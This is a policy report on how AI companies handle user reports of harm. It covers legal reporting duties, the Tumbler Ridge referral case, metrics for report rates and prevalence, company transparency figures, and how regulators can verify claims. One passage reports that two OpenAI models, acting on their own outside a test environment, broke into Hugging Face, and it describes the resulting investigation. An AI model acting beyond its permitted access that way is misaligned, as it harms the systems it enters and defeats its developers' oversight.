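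The American duty to report child sexual abuse material predates the AI laws and applies to online services of any size. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires providers to report apparent abuse material, including realistic computer-generated images, to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. Since 2024, providers have also had to report apparent child sex trafficking and online enticement of children, and to preserve what they report for a year.

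The law doesn't require providers to search for such material, so a company may first learn of it from a user report. A company with a long backlog might argue that it has no actual knowledge until somebody reads the report, which is another reason to read these reports first. Staff should also not try to reproduce the output, because they could create illegal images themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, provides a detection tool and guidance for other developers, which may help smaller firms that have no specialists.

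### Why most harmful conversations fall below the threshold

Report 4127 could describe a life-threatening illness, but it meets none of California's four definitions. It involves bad advice that the chatbot gave to one girl. A catastrophic risk requires more than 50 potential victims or $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control.

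Much more serious cases also fail to meet the threshold. According to the committee's analysis of AB 1988, clinicians have seen companion chatbots apparently worsen people's mental health, leading to delusions, self-harm, suicide and harm to others, and bereaved families have filed many lawsuits. Sixty suicides after 60 separate conversations would not count as one incident with more than 50 victims, even if the same fault in the same model contributed to all of them.

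A family's lawyer might argue under the third definition that a chatbot was out of control when it encouraged a suicide against its developer's rules. The developer could answer that it could have changed the model or switched it off at any time, and that "loss of control" refers to a model that escapes such measures. The statute doesn't define the phrase, and no court has decided the question.

The high threshold has a reasonable purpose, since an emergency office that received every complaint about self-harm would struggle to notice a stolen model or a biological threat. But the threshold also leaves the most common serious harms to the company's judgment, except where another law applies. If the girl in report 4127 lived in Dublin and went to hospital, the same conversation might count as a serious incident under European law, which the company would have to report within 15 days.

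### California's channel for the public

California's channel for public reports of critical safety incidents is open. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where members of the public and developers can submit reports confidentially. The page doesn't give the number of reports received, so outsiders can't tell how much people use it.

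The statute requires the channel to ask for the date of the event, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. An engineer could answer these questions. The mother in the example could not give reasons, since her case does not qualify, and few people outside a company would know about its internal use.

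The office may leave the public's reports unread, and its annual summary will cover only incidents it has reviewed, so the total would omit unread reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Legislators and the governor may also receive individual reports, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The office could make the channel easier to judge, without revealing any secrets, by publishing how many reports the public sent and how many it reviewed.

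New York must set up a similar channel, separate from its registration portal for developers. A new state office called DIGIT will administer the act, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's first annual summary is due in 2028.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Early in 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy explained what had happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

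In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers assessed whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. The company told nobody outside it because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its test for referral at the time. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It then shared that account with the police.

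Both the software and the reviewers had detected the danger, so more reviewers might have made no difference. The company had to choose between banning the account and calling the police, and the case did not meet its test for referral. A ban ends one account's access to the chatbot, but it doesn't make the person less dangerous, and the company may no longer be able to see what she does next.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its test more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a referral, and mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

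OpenAI dated its work with the experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began changing the test before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and had received no answer. If the new test was already in use, OpenAI had apparently not applied it to the accounts it had closed under the old one. Canada's government later asked the company to recheck a year of flagged messages, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The minister said OpenAI's chief executive had told him that reassessments were under way. Any company that loosens its test for referral should immediately recheck the cases it closed under the old test, starting with the most serious.

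Neither American state law would have required a referral, even if both had been in force. Fewer than 50 people died, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that the model did any of the three things that a catastrophic risk requires. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn police about conversations it had flagged, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

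### The privacy objection to wider referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Readers can't tell from the number whether the new test is too loose or still too strict.

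Referring more users to the police would mean reporting many innocent people. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a killing. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would also flag about 10,000 people who are writing crime novels, joking or venting anger, or more than 1,100 for each real attacker it catches. Human review removes most of them, but reviewers under pressure to avoid another Tumbler Ridge will tend to refer doubtful cases, since nobody will blame them for an unnecessary call. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

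The Tyee (2026) also warns that if people believe a conversation about their worst thoughts may reach the police under rules they can't see, the most vulnerable may stop talking about those thoughts. The article adds that nobody has studied this effect. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

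According to a news report that Rijo describes, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

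The referral may have saved the boy's life. But if the lawyer is right, OpenAI left out the chatbot's side of the conversation, which might embarrass the company, and investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had discouraged, ignored or encouraged the man. A company that refers a case should send both sides of the relevant exchange and leave out unrelated conversations.

The objections justify a narrow test for referral and published criteria, but not silence about a credible threat to kill a child. Two people, one of them with clinical training, could make each decision and record their reasons. The company could ask the police afterwards whether the referral was useful, because reviewers can't otherwise tell whether their judgment is improving.

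Companies can also take steps short of calling the police, such as referring the user to a crisis line or messaging a parent, and they need to test these steps as carefully as any repair to a model. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report which found that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers had not alerted their parents. An outside tester can check for this failure by linking a teenager's test account to a parent's and recording whether an alert arrives and how long it takes.

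## Turning reports into figures that can be published and compared

A company that logs user reports can publish many figures about them, but most are easy to misread. A rise in reports might mean the chatbot has become more dangerous, or only that the company made the report button bigger. To tell the difference, readers need several measures, including one that doesn't depend on user reports.

### Seven measures

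| Measure | Formula | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Number of user reports in the period | How much work reviewers have | How much harm occurred |
| Report rate | Reports ÷ conversations × 1,000,000 | Reporting relative to use | Whether the model or the button caused a change |
| Share upheld | Upheld reports ÷ reports decided | How often reviewers agree with users | Whether the reviewers are right |
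| Time to action | Median and 95th percentile, from arrival to action | The typical wait and the long waits | Whether the action worked |
| Reversal rate | Decisions reversed ÷ decisions appealed | How often a second look changes the result | Mistakes that nobody appeals |
| Repeat failures | Repaired faults that return within 90 days ÷ faults repaired | Whether repairs last | Returns that nobody reports or tests for |
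| Prevalence | Harmful conversations in a random sample ÷ conversations sampled | How common harm is | The rate of very rare harms |

Companies should report both the median time to action and the 95th percentile, because the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The 95th percentile is the time within which the company acted on 95% of reports. Both figures must include reports that are still open, and an automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count as action. Suppose a company receives 100 severe reports, acts on 90 within six hours and leaves ten untouched for a month. Its 95th percentile is over a month if it counts every report, but under six hours if it counts only closed ones.

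A low reversal rate may mean that reviewers decide well, or that the second reviewer defers to the first. A company can get a better estimate of its error rate by having someone review a random sample of already decided reports without seeing the original decisions.

Repeat failures are also easy to undercount because people don't always report them. If a fault harms five people after its supposed repair, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that the company hears nothing is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The company therefore has to retest the fault as well as wait for new reports.

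### How much of the harm do users report?

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a week. It receives 20,000 user reports, or 200 per million conversations, and upholds 6,000 of them, or 30%. Reviewers also read a random sample of 100,000 conversations and find 30 harmful ones. The estimate for the whole service is:

30 ÷ 100,000 × 100,000,000 = 30,000 harmful conversations a week

Another random sample would probably contain a few more or a few less than 30. The 95% interval for a count of 30 runs from about 20 to 43, so the weekly total is probably between 20,000 and 43,000. If each upheld report concerns a separate conversation, then:

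Share of harm reported = 6,000 ÷ 30,000 = 20%

Users report about a fifth of the harm, or between 14% and 30% if we replace 30,000 with the ends of the interval. The company would not learn of the rest from its reporting channel.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The sample covers every kind of conversation. If the company can't read business customers' chats, the estimate doesn't apply to them.
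- Reviewers use the same definition of harm for the sample as for the reports.
- The reports concern the same week as the sample, although a parent may find a conversation a month later.
- No two upheld reports concern the same conversation. If the 6,000 reports cover only 4,000 conversations, the share falls to 13%.
- Reviewers label every conversation correctly.

If the company makes its button more visible and twice as many people report, the report rate doubles even though the model hasn't changed. The next table adds two cases in which the harm changes too. It assumes that mistaken reports depend only on how visible the button is.

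| Situation | Harmful conversations | Reports | Upheld | Reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 (30%) | 200 |
| More visible button | 30,000 | 40,000 | 12,000 (30%) | 400 |
| More visible button, half the harm | 15,000 | 34,000 | 6,000 (18%) | 340 |
| Less visible button, twice the harm | 60,000 | 13,000 | 6,000 (46%) | 130 |

The last service is the most dangerous and has the lowest report rate. Three of the four cases have the same number of upheld reports, while the harm varies fourfold. A regulator that treated a high count as a sign of danger would encourage companies to hide the reporting button, as Facebook's low complaint figures in Germany suggest.

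Prevalence estimates are imprecise for rare harms. If only one of the 100,000 sampled conversations involved instructions for an overdose, the 95% interval for the whole service would be about 25 to 5,600 such conversations a week, which is too wide to be useful. For harms this rare, a single well-documented user report is more useful because it proves that the model can give such instructions. The sample is also too small to detect modest changes. A fall from 30 harmful conversations to 20 in the next sample could easily be chance, though a fall to 15 probably would not be.

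### What labeling errors do to the estimate

Even at one minute per conversation, 42 reviewers would need a full working week to read 100,000 conversations, so most companies will use software for some of the labeling. When a harm is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases.

Suppose the software catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. In the sample, it would flag 27 of the 30 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. The company would estimate 127,000 harmful conversations a week, more than four times the true number. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) confirms that false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare.

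A standard correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, removes the error if the company knows how often its software is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the software flags, here 0.9. Specificity is the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag, here 0.999. With a measured rate of 0.00127, the formula gives the correct rate, 0.0003. But if the software actually flags 1.2 harmless conversations in every 1,000 and the company still believes it flags one, the formula gives about 52,000 harmful conversations a week instead of 30,000.

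It is safer to have people read the 127 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms. This review won't find the three harmful conversations the software missed. To estimate how many it misses in general, the company can test it on conversations that people have already labeled, as long as these resemble its users' conversations.

A check that misses many failures causes the opposite error, making the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions. If a judge that catches a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms reports a failure rate of 10%, the true rate is about 50%. The paper offers such figures as an illustration, since it measured the judge on types of failure rather than individual answers. In one case the judge reported no failures, and the formula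 can't produce a useful estimate from a zero. A company that publishes "our monitoring found no harmful conversations" should therefore also publish what share of harmful conversations its monitoring would have caught.

Software can also reduce the number of conversations people need to read. Suppose it rates 1 million of the 100 million conversations as risky, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewers could read a sample of 10,000 from the risky group and 40,000 from the rest. Since that is 1 in 100 of the risky group and 1 in 2,475 of the rest, each harmful conversation they found would count as 100 if it came from the risky group and 2,475 if it did not. The estimate would be somewhat more precise than the original one, and reviewers would read half as many conversations.

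Companies can sample private chats without having employees read them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) drew random conversations from Claude.ai and used language models to look for signs that people were giving up their own judgment to the chatbot. Researchers saw summaries that left out identifying details. In a check, the screening software kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

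### Under-reporting of drug side effects

Medicine has a much longer record of comparing reports with independent counts. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the side effects that researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

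Even serious reactions mostly went unreported. In the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was 85%. Some studies in general practice found better reporting of serious reactions, but in the hospital studies that looked at them, the median share unreported was 95%.

Reporting rates can also vary widely for similar illnesses. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% reached the national monitoring program. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, 72% of cases were reported. All the Australian patients came from one center, which may have been unusually careful about reporting.

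These findings make the 20% in the chatbot example look fairly optimistic, although pressing a button is easier than filling in a medical form. An AI company can't use them to scale up its own reports and has to measure its own reporting rate, because the estimated total varies widely with that rate. If users reported 6% of harmful conversations, 6,000 upheld reports would imply 100,000 harmful conversations. At 2% the total would be 300,000, and at 18% it would be about 33,000.

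### OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published some of the few estimates of this kind from any chatbot company. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.

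The two suicide figures for ChatGPT differ threefold, partly because one is based on people and the other on messages. A rival that published only its figure for messages could look safer than ChatGPT without being safer.

Both figures measure distress among users, not how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI said that the rate of responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't publish the rates before and after. A 65% drop could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did give absolute scores for a set of difficult test conversations, on which compliance rose from 77% to 91%, but it warned that these don't represent ordinary use.

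OpenAI acknowledged that rare events are hard to measure, and it disclosed that clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. But it gave no margin of error for its estimates, and it warned that later figures might not be comparable. A company that changes its method can measure one period with both the old and new methods to show how much of any change in its figures comes from the method.

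### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had received 485,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. The newspaper's headline was that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill later cited the story.

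Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it whether they were reporting an AI-generated image, a text prompt asking for one, or a photograph of a real child in a model's training data. All of Amazon's reports were of the last kind. Before training its models, Amazon had compared images from the public web with a database of known abuse material. It told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

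An NCMEC official called Amazon's reports "inactionable" because they gave investigators little or no information about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. Amazon said it didn't have those details and had deliberately set its software to flag too much so as not to miss anything.

Amazon later had people review its reports for the whole year. They confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 suspected items, or about one for every 250 false alarms. Amazon withdrew the rest and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives "more than 400,000", roughly the old total minus Amazon's reports. The increase over 2024 is therefore about sixfold instead of 22-fold.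 More than 200,000 of the remaining reports still don't contain enough information to show how anyone used AI.

Besides applying the AI label to hundreds of thousands of reports that had nothing to do with AI-generated images, companies left it off most of the files that were AI-generated. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while the companies that sent the reports had marked only about 11,000.

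A company that never checked its training data would have reported nothing and looked better than Amazon. Publishing the share of reports that a human had confirmed, with a sentence on what each report counted, would have prevented most of the confusion. NCMEC also names companies whose reports mostly lack the information needed to work out where an offense took place. Its list for 2025 included Amazon's AI division, xAI and the company behind Character.AI, and NCMEC says the first two improved early in 2026. A count of referrals to the authorities is more informative when published with the share that the authorities could use.

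### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's transparency page gives six-monthly figures on the accounts it bans. The last column below is a calculation from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned ÷ appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

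Anthropic deserves credit for publishing how many bans it overturned, but readers can't tell why bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, or why appeals became over three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have had more abusive users, or a new detection system may have banned many innocent ones. The company has also widened its stated grounds for bans. Anthropic (2025) cited its usage policy, and by January 2026 Anthropic (2026) had added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Logging in from an unsupported country is very different from asking for help with a weapon, so the company should count these bans separately.

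Anthropic changed the unit it uses for its child safety figures. It sent NCMEC 613 "pieces of content" in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then 15,079 "reports" in the first half of 2026. During that time it also added software that looks for previously unknown material. Anthropic (2026) helpfully divides the latest total into three types, but these add up to 14,825, and it doesn't explain the other 254.

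OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. This is about eight times Anthropic's figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT has a worse problem. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and its total includes supplementary reports. Neither company's page gives the number of conversations or users, so readers can't calculate a rate. Both pages also omit the number of user reports and the prevalence of harmful answers.

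Readers looking for figures on user reports have to use the companies' DSA filings, which follow the EU's common template. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and explains several choices that affect the figures. OpenAI sorts notices by what the user alleged, even if reviewers later found a different violation. If it takes two actions against one item, it counts both. It records a warning to a user as a suspension because the template apparently has no better category for it.

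OpenAI's way of calculating waiting times can produce misleading figures. For each broad category, it takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median wait of two hours, and two others have ten notices each, with medians of 100 and 200 hours. The published figure would be 100 hours, although nearly all the notices were in the subcategory with a two-hour median. With different numbers, the same method could make long waits look short. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the method, but a median of all the notices would be just as easy to calculate.

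Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, and only eight months of 2025, while OpenAI's report covers twelve. Anthropic's report notes that the template is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai, which is a reasonable complaint because lawmakers designed the template for services that remove posts.

### What laws and bills ask for

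California's SB 243 requires much less. Besides reporting the yearly count of crisis referrals, operators of companion chatbots must describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from giving answers about suicidal thoughts or actions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

The only figure is the number of referrals, and it has no denominator. An operator with 5,000 referrals may have referred nearly everyone who needed help or missed nine people in ten. If referrals double, the chatbot may have gained users, improved its detection or caused more distress.

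An earlier version of the bill would have produced better figures. It required operators to report how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts among users and how many times the chatbot had brought up the subject itself. It also required regular independent audits. Readers could have used the first count to calculate referrals per detection. The second was the only figure in either version that concerned the chatbot's own behavior. Both counts would still have depended on the operator's software, so an operator with poor detection would have reported low numbers that looked reassuring.

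Two related proposals leave the choice of measures to regulators. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model state law drafted for three advocacy groups, would require chatbot providers to assess risks to users and publish information every month, using metrics set by the attorney general. A federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), followed in July. It would require monthly assessments of harm, emotional dependence and compulsive use, with results published at least quarterly. The Federal Trade Commission would have a year after enactment to define the metrics.

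The federal bill and the model law leave the details to regulators, which makes sense because a legislature can't easily amend a formula once companies learn to exploit it. But neither specifies any measure or requires a random sample, so the regulator could settle for counts of reports. The federal bill's quarterly publication suits rare harms better than the model law's monthly schedule. With 30 harmful conversations in a typical sample, monthly figures would rise and fall by chance, and newspapers would report the changes as real.

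State legislatures may also produce many incompatible sets of figures. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 98 chatbot bills in 34 states as of March 2026, with widely differing definitions of a chatbot.

### A minimum table for comparable reports

A regulator could require every large chatbot service to fill in one short table. The entries below continue the example of the service with 100 million conversations a week. The figures for waiting times, appeals and repairs are invented.

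| Item | Example entry | Rule that keeps it comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | Define a conversation, and list the products and countries covered |
| User reports | 20,000 (200 per million), about 19,000 separate conversations | Include email, web forms and app stores |
| Decisions | 6,000 upheld, 14,000 rejected, none open | Count a report as decided only after review |
| Time to action, severe reports | Median 5 hours, 95th percentile 4 days | Include open reports, ignore automatic replies |
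| Appeals | 700 received, 84 decisions reversed (12%) | Add the error rate from rereading a random sample of decisions |
| Repeat failures | 6 of 40 faults repaired last quarter (15%) | Retest for 90 days and on every new model |
| Prevalence | 300 per million (95% interval 200 to 430) | State the sample size, who labeled it and the labeling error rates |
| Share of harm reported | 20% (14% to 30%) | Count each conversation once, and use one definition of harm |
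| Changes since the last table | Report button moved to the main screen | Give one period under both the old and the new method |

A small service can't read 100,000 conversations a week, but it could pool a year's sample, or publish the other rows and give only an upper limit for prevalence. Large companies have a different worry, because the first one to announce 30,000 harmful conversations a week will make headlines, while a rival that has never measured its own can stay silent. That is a good argument for a law requiring them all to publish on the same date.

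The definition of harm is the hardest thing to standardize, and in the United States the First Amendment may prevent a state from imposing one. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by having every company label the same 500 test conversations under its own rules. If one company's reviewers labeled 200 of them harmful and another's labeled 100, readers would know that the second company's low reported prevalence of harmful outputs might come from a narrower definition.

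## How regulators can check what companies publish

A company can fill in every row of a standard table and still publish wrong figures, by mistake or on purpose. *Verification* means checking a published statement against evidence the company did not choose. Some checks can be done in an afternoon with only a web browser, while others require weeks of work inside the company and a large computing budget.

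| Method, from cheapest to most intrusive | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare documents | Two statements contradict each other | Whether consistent statements are true |
| Send test reports | The company loses reports, ignores them or answers late | Whether it decides real cases correctly |
| Demand records | What staff did, and when they knew of a problem | What nobody wrote down |
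| Reread a random sample of closed cases | How often reviewers decide wrongly | Harm that nobody reported |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Whether people follow the written procedure | How common a problem is |
| Give researchers data | Patterns that the company never looked for | Anything missing from the data |
| Test the model | A particular version gives dangerous answers | How often users receive them |
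| Carry out a full audit | Whether the company's controls work together | Anything outside the audit's terms |

A regulator should usually start with the cheap checks, because they show where an expensive one is worth the money.

### Comparing documents and sending test reports

Comparing published documents requires no special legal power, and it helped Germany's Federal Office of Justice show that Facebook's complaint figures were incomplete. For AI developers, a regulator can compare the safety framework with the model report. If the framework promises an outside evaluation before every release and the report names no evaluator, the regulator can ask whether the evaluation took place. Figures kept by someone else are better evidence than a second document from the same company. For example, a regulator can compare the number of child abuse reports that a company says it sent with the number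 that NCMEC received.

A *test report* is a user report that the regulator writes itself. An investigator opens an ordinary account, obtains a harmful answer, reports it as a parent might and notes the time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this method to show that OpenAI rarely replied. If the regulator can also demand the company's log, it can check whether each test report appears there.

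Suppose a regulator sends 200 test reports and 20 are missing from the log. The company loses an estimated 10% of reports, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. If the log contains 18,000 user reports for a typical week, the company probably received between 19,400 and 21,200.

This estimate assumes that the test reports resemble real ones. Suppose the company lost 2 of the 150 test reports that investigators sent through the report button and 18 of the 50 they sent by email. The loss rates are 1.3% for the button, 36% for email and 10% overall. If only 5% of real reports arrive by email, the company loses about 3% of all real reports. The regulator should therefore publish a separate rate for each route. In this case, the company could also see from the rates that its inbox is broken.

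Investigators need to vary the accounts, devices and wording they use for test reports, or staff may recognize the tests and handle them with unusual care. They should also send few reports of invented emergencies, such as overdoses, because these take reviewers' time away from real ones.

### Demanding records and rereading closed cases

A company's records can show what a published summary left out. If a model report gives one score on a test of laboratory skills, the regulator should ask for every run of that test, since the model may have scored higher in a run with better tools. Records can also show when engineers first learned of an incident, which determines whether the company met New York's 72-hour deadline. A missing record is harder to interpret, since staff may have destroyed it or never made it. The law therefore needs to specify what records companies must keep.

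For user reports, the most useful records are the closed cases. Take a service that rejects 14,000 reports a week, as in the earlier example. If 5% of those decisions are wrong, the company wrongly turns away 700 reports a week. A regulator doesn't have to read thousands of files to notice. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one wrongly closed report is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The sample size needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the number of reports, so a sample of 60 would also be enough for a service that rejected 14 million reports.

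A sample of 60 cases is useful for detecting a problem but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If reviewers find one error among the 60, the true rate could be from well under 1% to about 9%. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 60 will contain no errors more than half the time. The regulator would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To measure the rate, the regulator might read 600 cases. If 30 of those were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 3.5% and 7%.

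Regulators need to sample severe reports separately. If one report in 100 is severe, more than half of random samples of 60 reports will contain no severe ones, and a regulator who draws such a sample will learn only how the company handles complaints about milder harms.

Two reviewers should reread each case without seeing the original decision. In the United States, they should apply the company's own rules to avoid a dispute over whether the state may impose its definition of harm. A decision should count as wrong only when both reviewers disagree with it, because even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

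The regulator has to draw the sample itself, since the calculation works only if every closed report has the same chance of selection. A company that chooses the files can reread 200 cases, discard the bad ones and hand over 60 good ones. The regulator's chance of finding an error then falls from 95% to zero, and asking for 6,000 files chosen the same way wouldn't help. An honest company can also bias the sample by picking complete files in English, which its reviewers probably handled better than the rest.

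A safer procedure starts with a numbered list of every closed report. The regulator keeps a copy, draws numbers at random and collects those files the same day, so that nobody has time to alter them. Test reports also help because they can reveal whether reports are missing from the list, which sampling from the list can't do.

### Staff, whistleblowers and researchers

Investigators can interview reviewers separately from their managers and ask each reviewer to explain a recent decision. If the log shows that a reviewer closed a case in eight seconds, she may explain that her manager had told her to clear 500 cases before lunch, which the log wouldn't record. One person's account may be mistaken or reflect a grievance, so it is most useful for deciding which records to demand next.

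Staff who know the most about a reporting channel may not be legally protected if they speak up about it. The Illinois General Assembly's act protects employees who work on critical safety incidents. Someone who reads complaints about eating disorders may not meet that description, and a contractor who does the same work may not count as an employee. A company can close this gap by extending the same protection to everyone who handles user reports.

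Outside researchers can look for problems that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of. Under the DSA, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These rules start applying to ChatGPT in January 2027, but OpenAI may argue that they cover only ChatGPT's search function. None of the three American frontier laws gives researchers a comparable right.

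A researcher with a year of anonymous complaint records could check, for example, whether the company rejects complaints in Greek more often than complaints in English. She couldn't detect complaints that the company had removed before sharing the data, so the regulator should first compare the data with its own test reports.

### Testing the model, and who pays for it

A regulator can test a model directly by asking it for dangerous help and recording what it does. A harmful answer proves that this version can give one under those conditions, whatever the company claims in its documents. The regulator also has to confirm that it is testing the version the public uses, for instance by sending the same prompts through an ordinary account and comparing the refusal rates. To measure what the model can do without its filters, the regulator needs a version that only the company can supply.

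Such work can be expensive. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for use of a model through its programming interface. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigation used a model from the same family as the models that broke in.

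This is a small sum for a large developer, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which the state laws' fuller duties begin, but it could pay several salaries at a nonprofit or state agency. If only the company under investigation can easily afford the computation, investigators will tend to accept the company's own results.

Free credits are a weaker incentive than a fee, because METR can't pay its staff with them. But a company that supplies them can influence how far an investigation goes. When the credits run out, investigators have to stop or ask for more, and they may hesitate to propose the experiment the company would like least. OpenAI may never have used this influence, but outsiders can't easily confirm that.

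Investigators who want to reproduce an attack have little choice but to use a related model, since they need one that behaves like the attacker. If they also use it to read thousands of pages of logs, it may miss the same things the original models missed. People, or another company's model, could reread a random sample of those pages to show how much it missed.

A regulator could remove the financial dependence by charging every developer. Illinois can already charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, as Levi and colleagues note. If the legislature let the agency spend some of that money on computation, investigators wouldn't have to ask for it from the company they were investigating.

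### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office has broader powers to verify developers' statements than any of the three states has under its frontier law. It can check whether providers have documented their general-purpose models, adopted a copyright policy and summarized their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

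Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require access to it and order corrective measures, as Gao explains. It can also make a provider withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Act allows an evaluation when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk or when a provider's documents are insufficient, so a provider can't end an inquiry by sending a vague answer.

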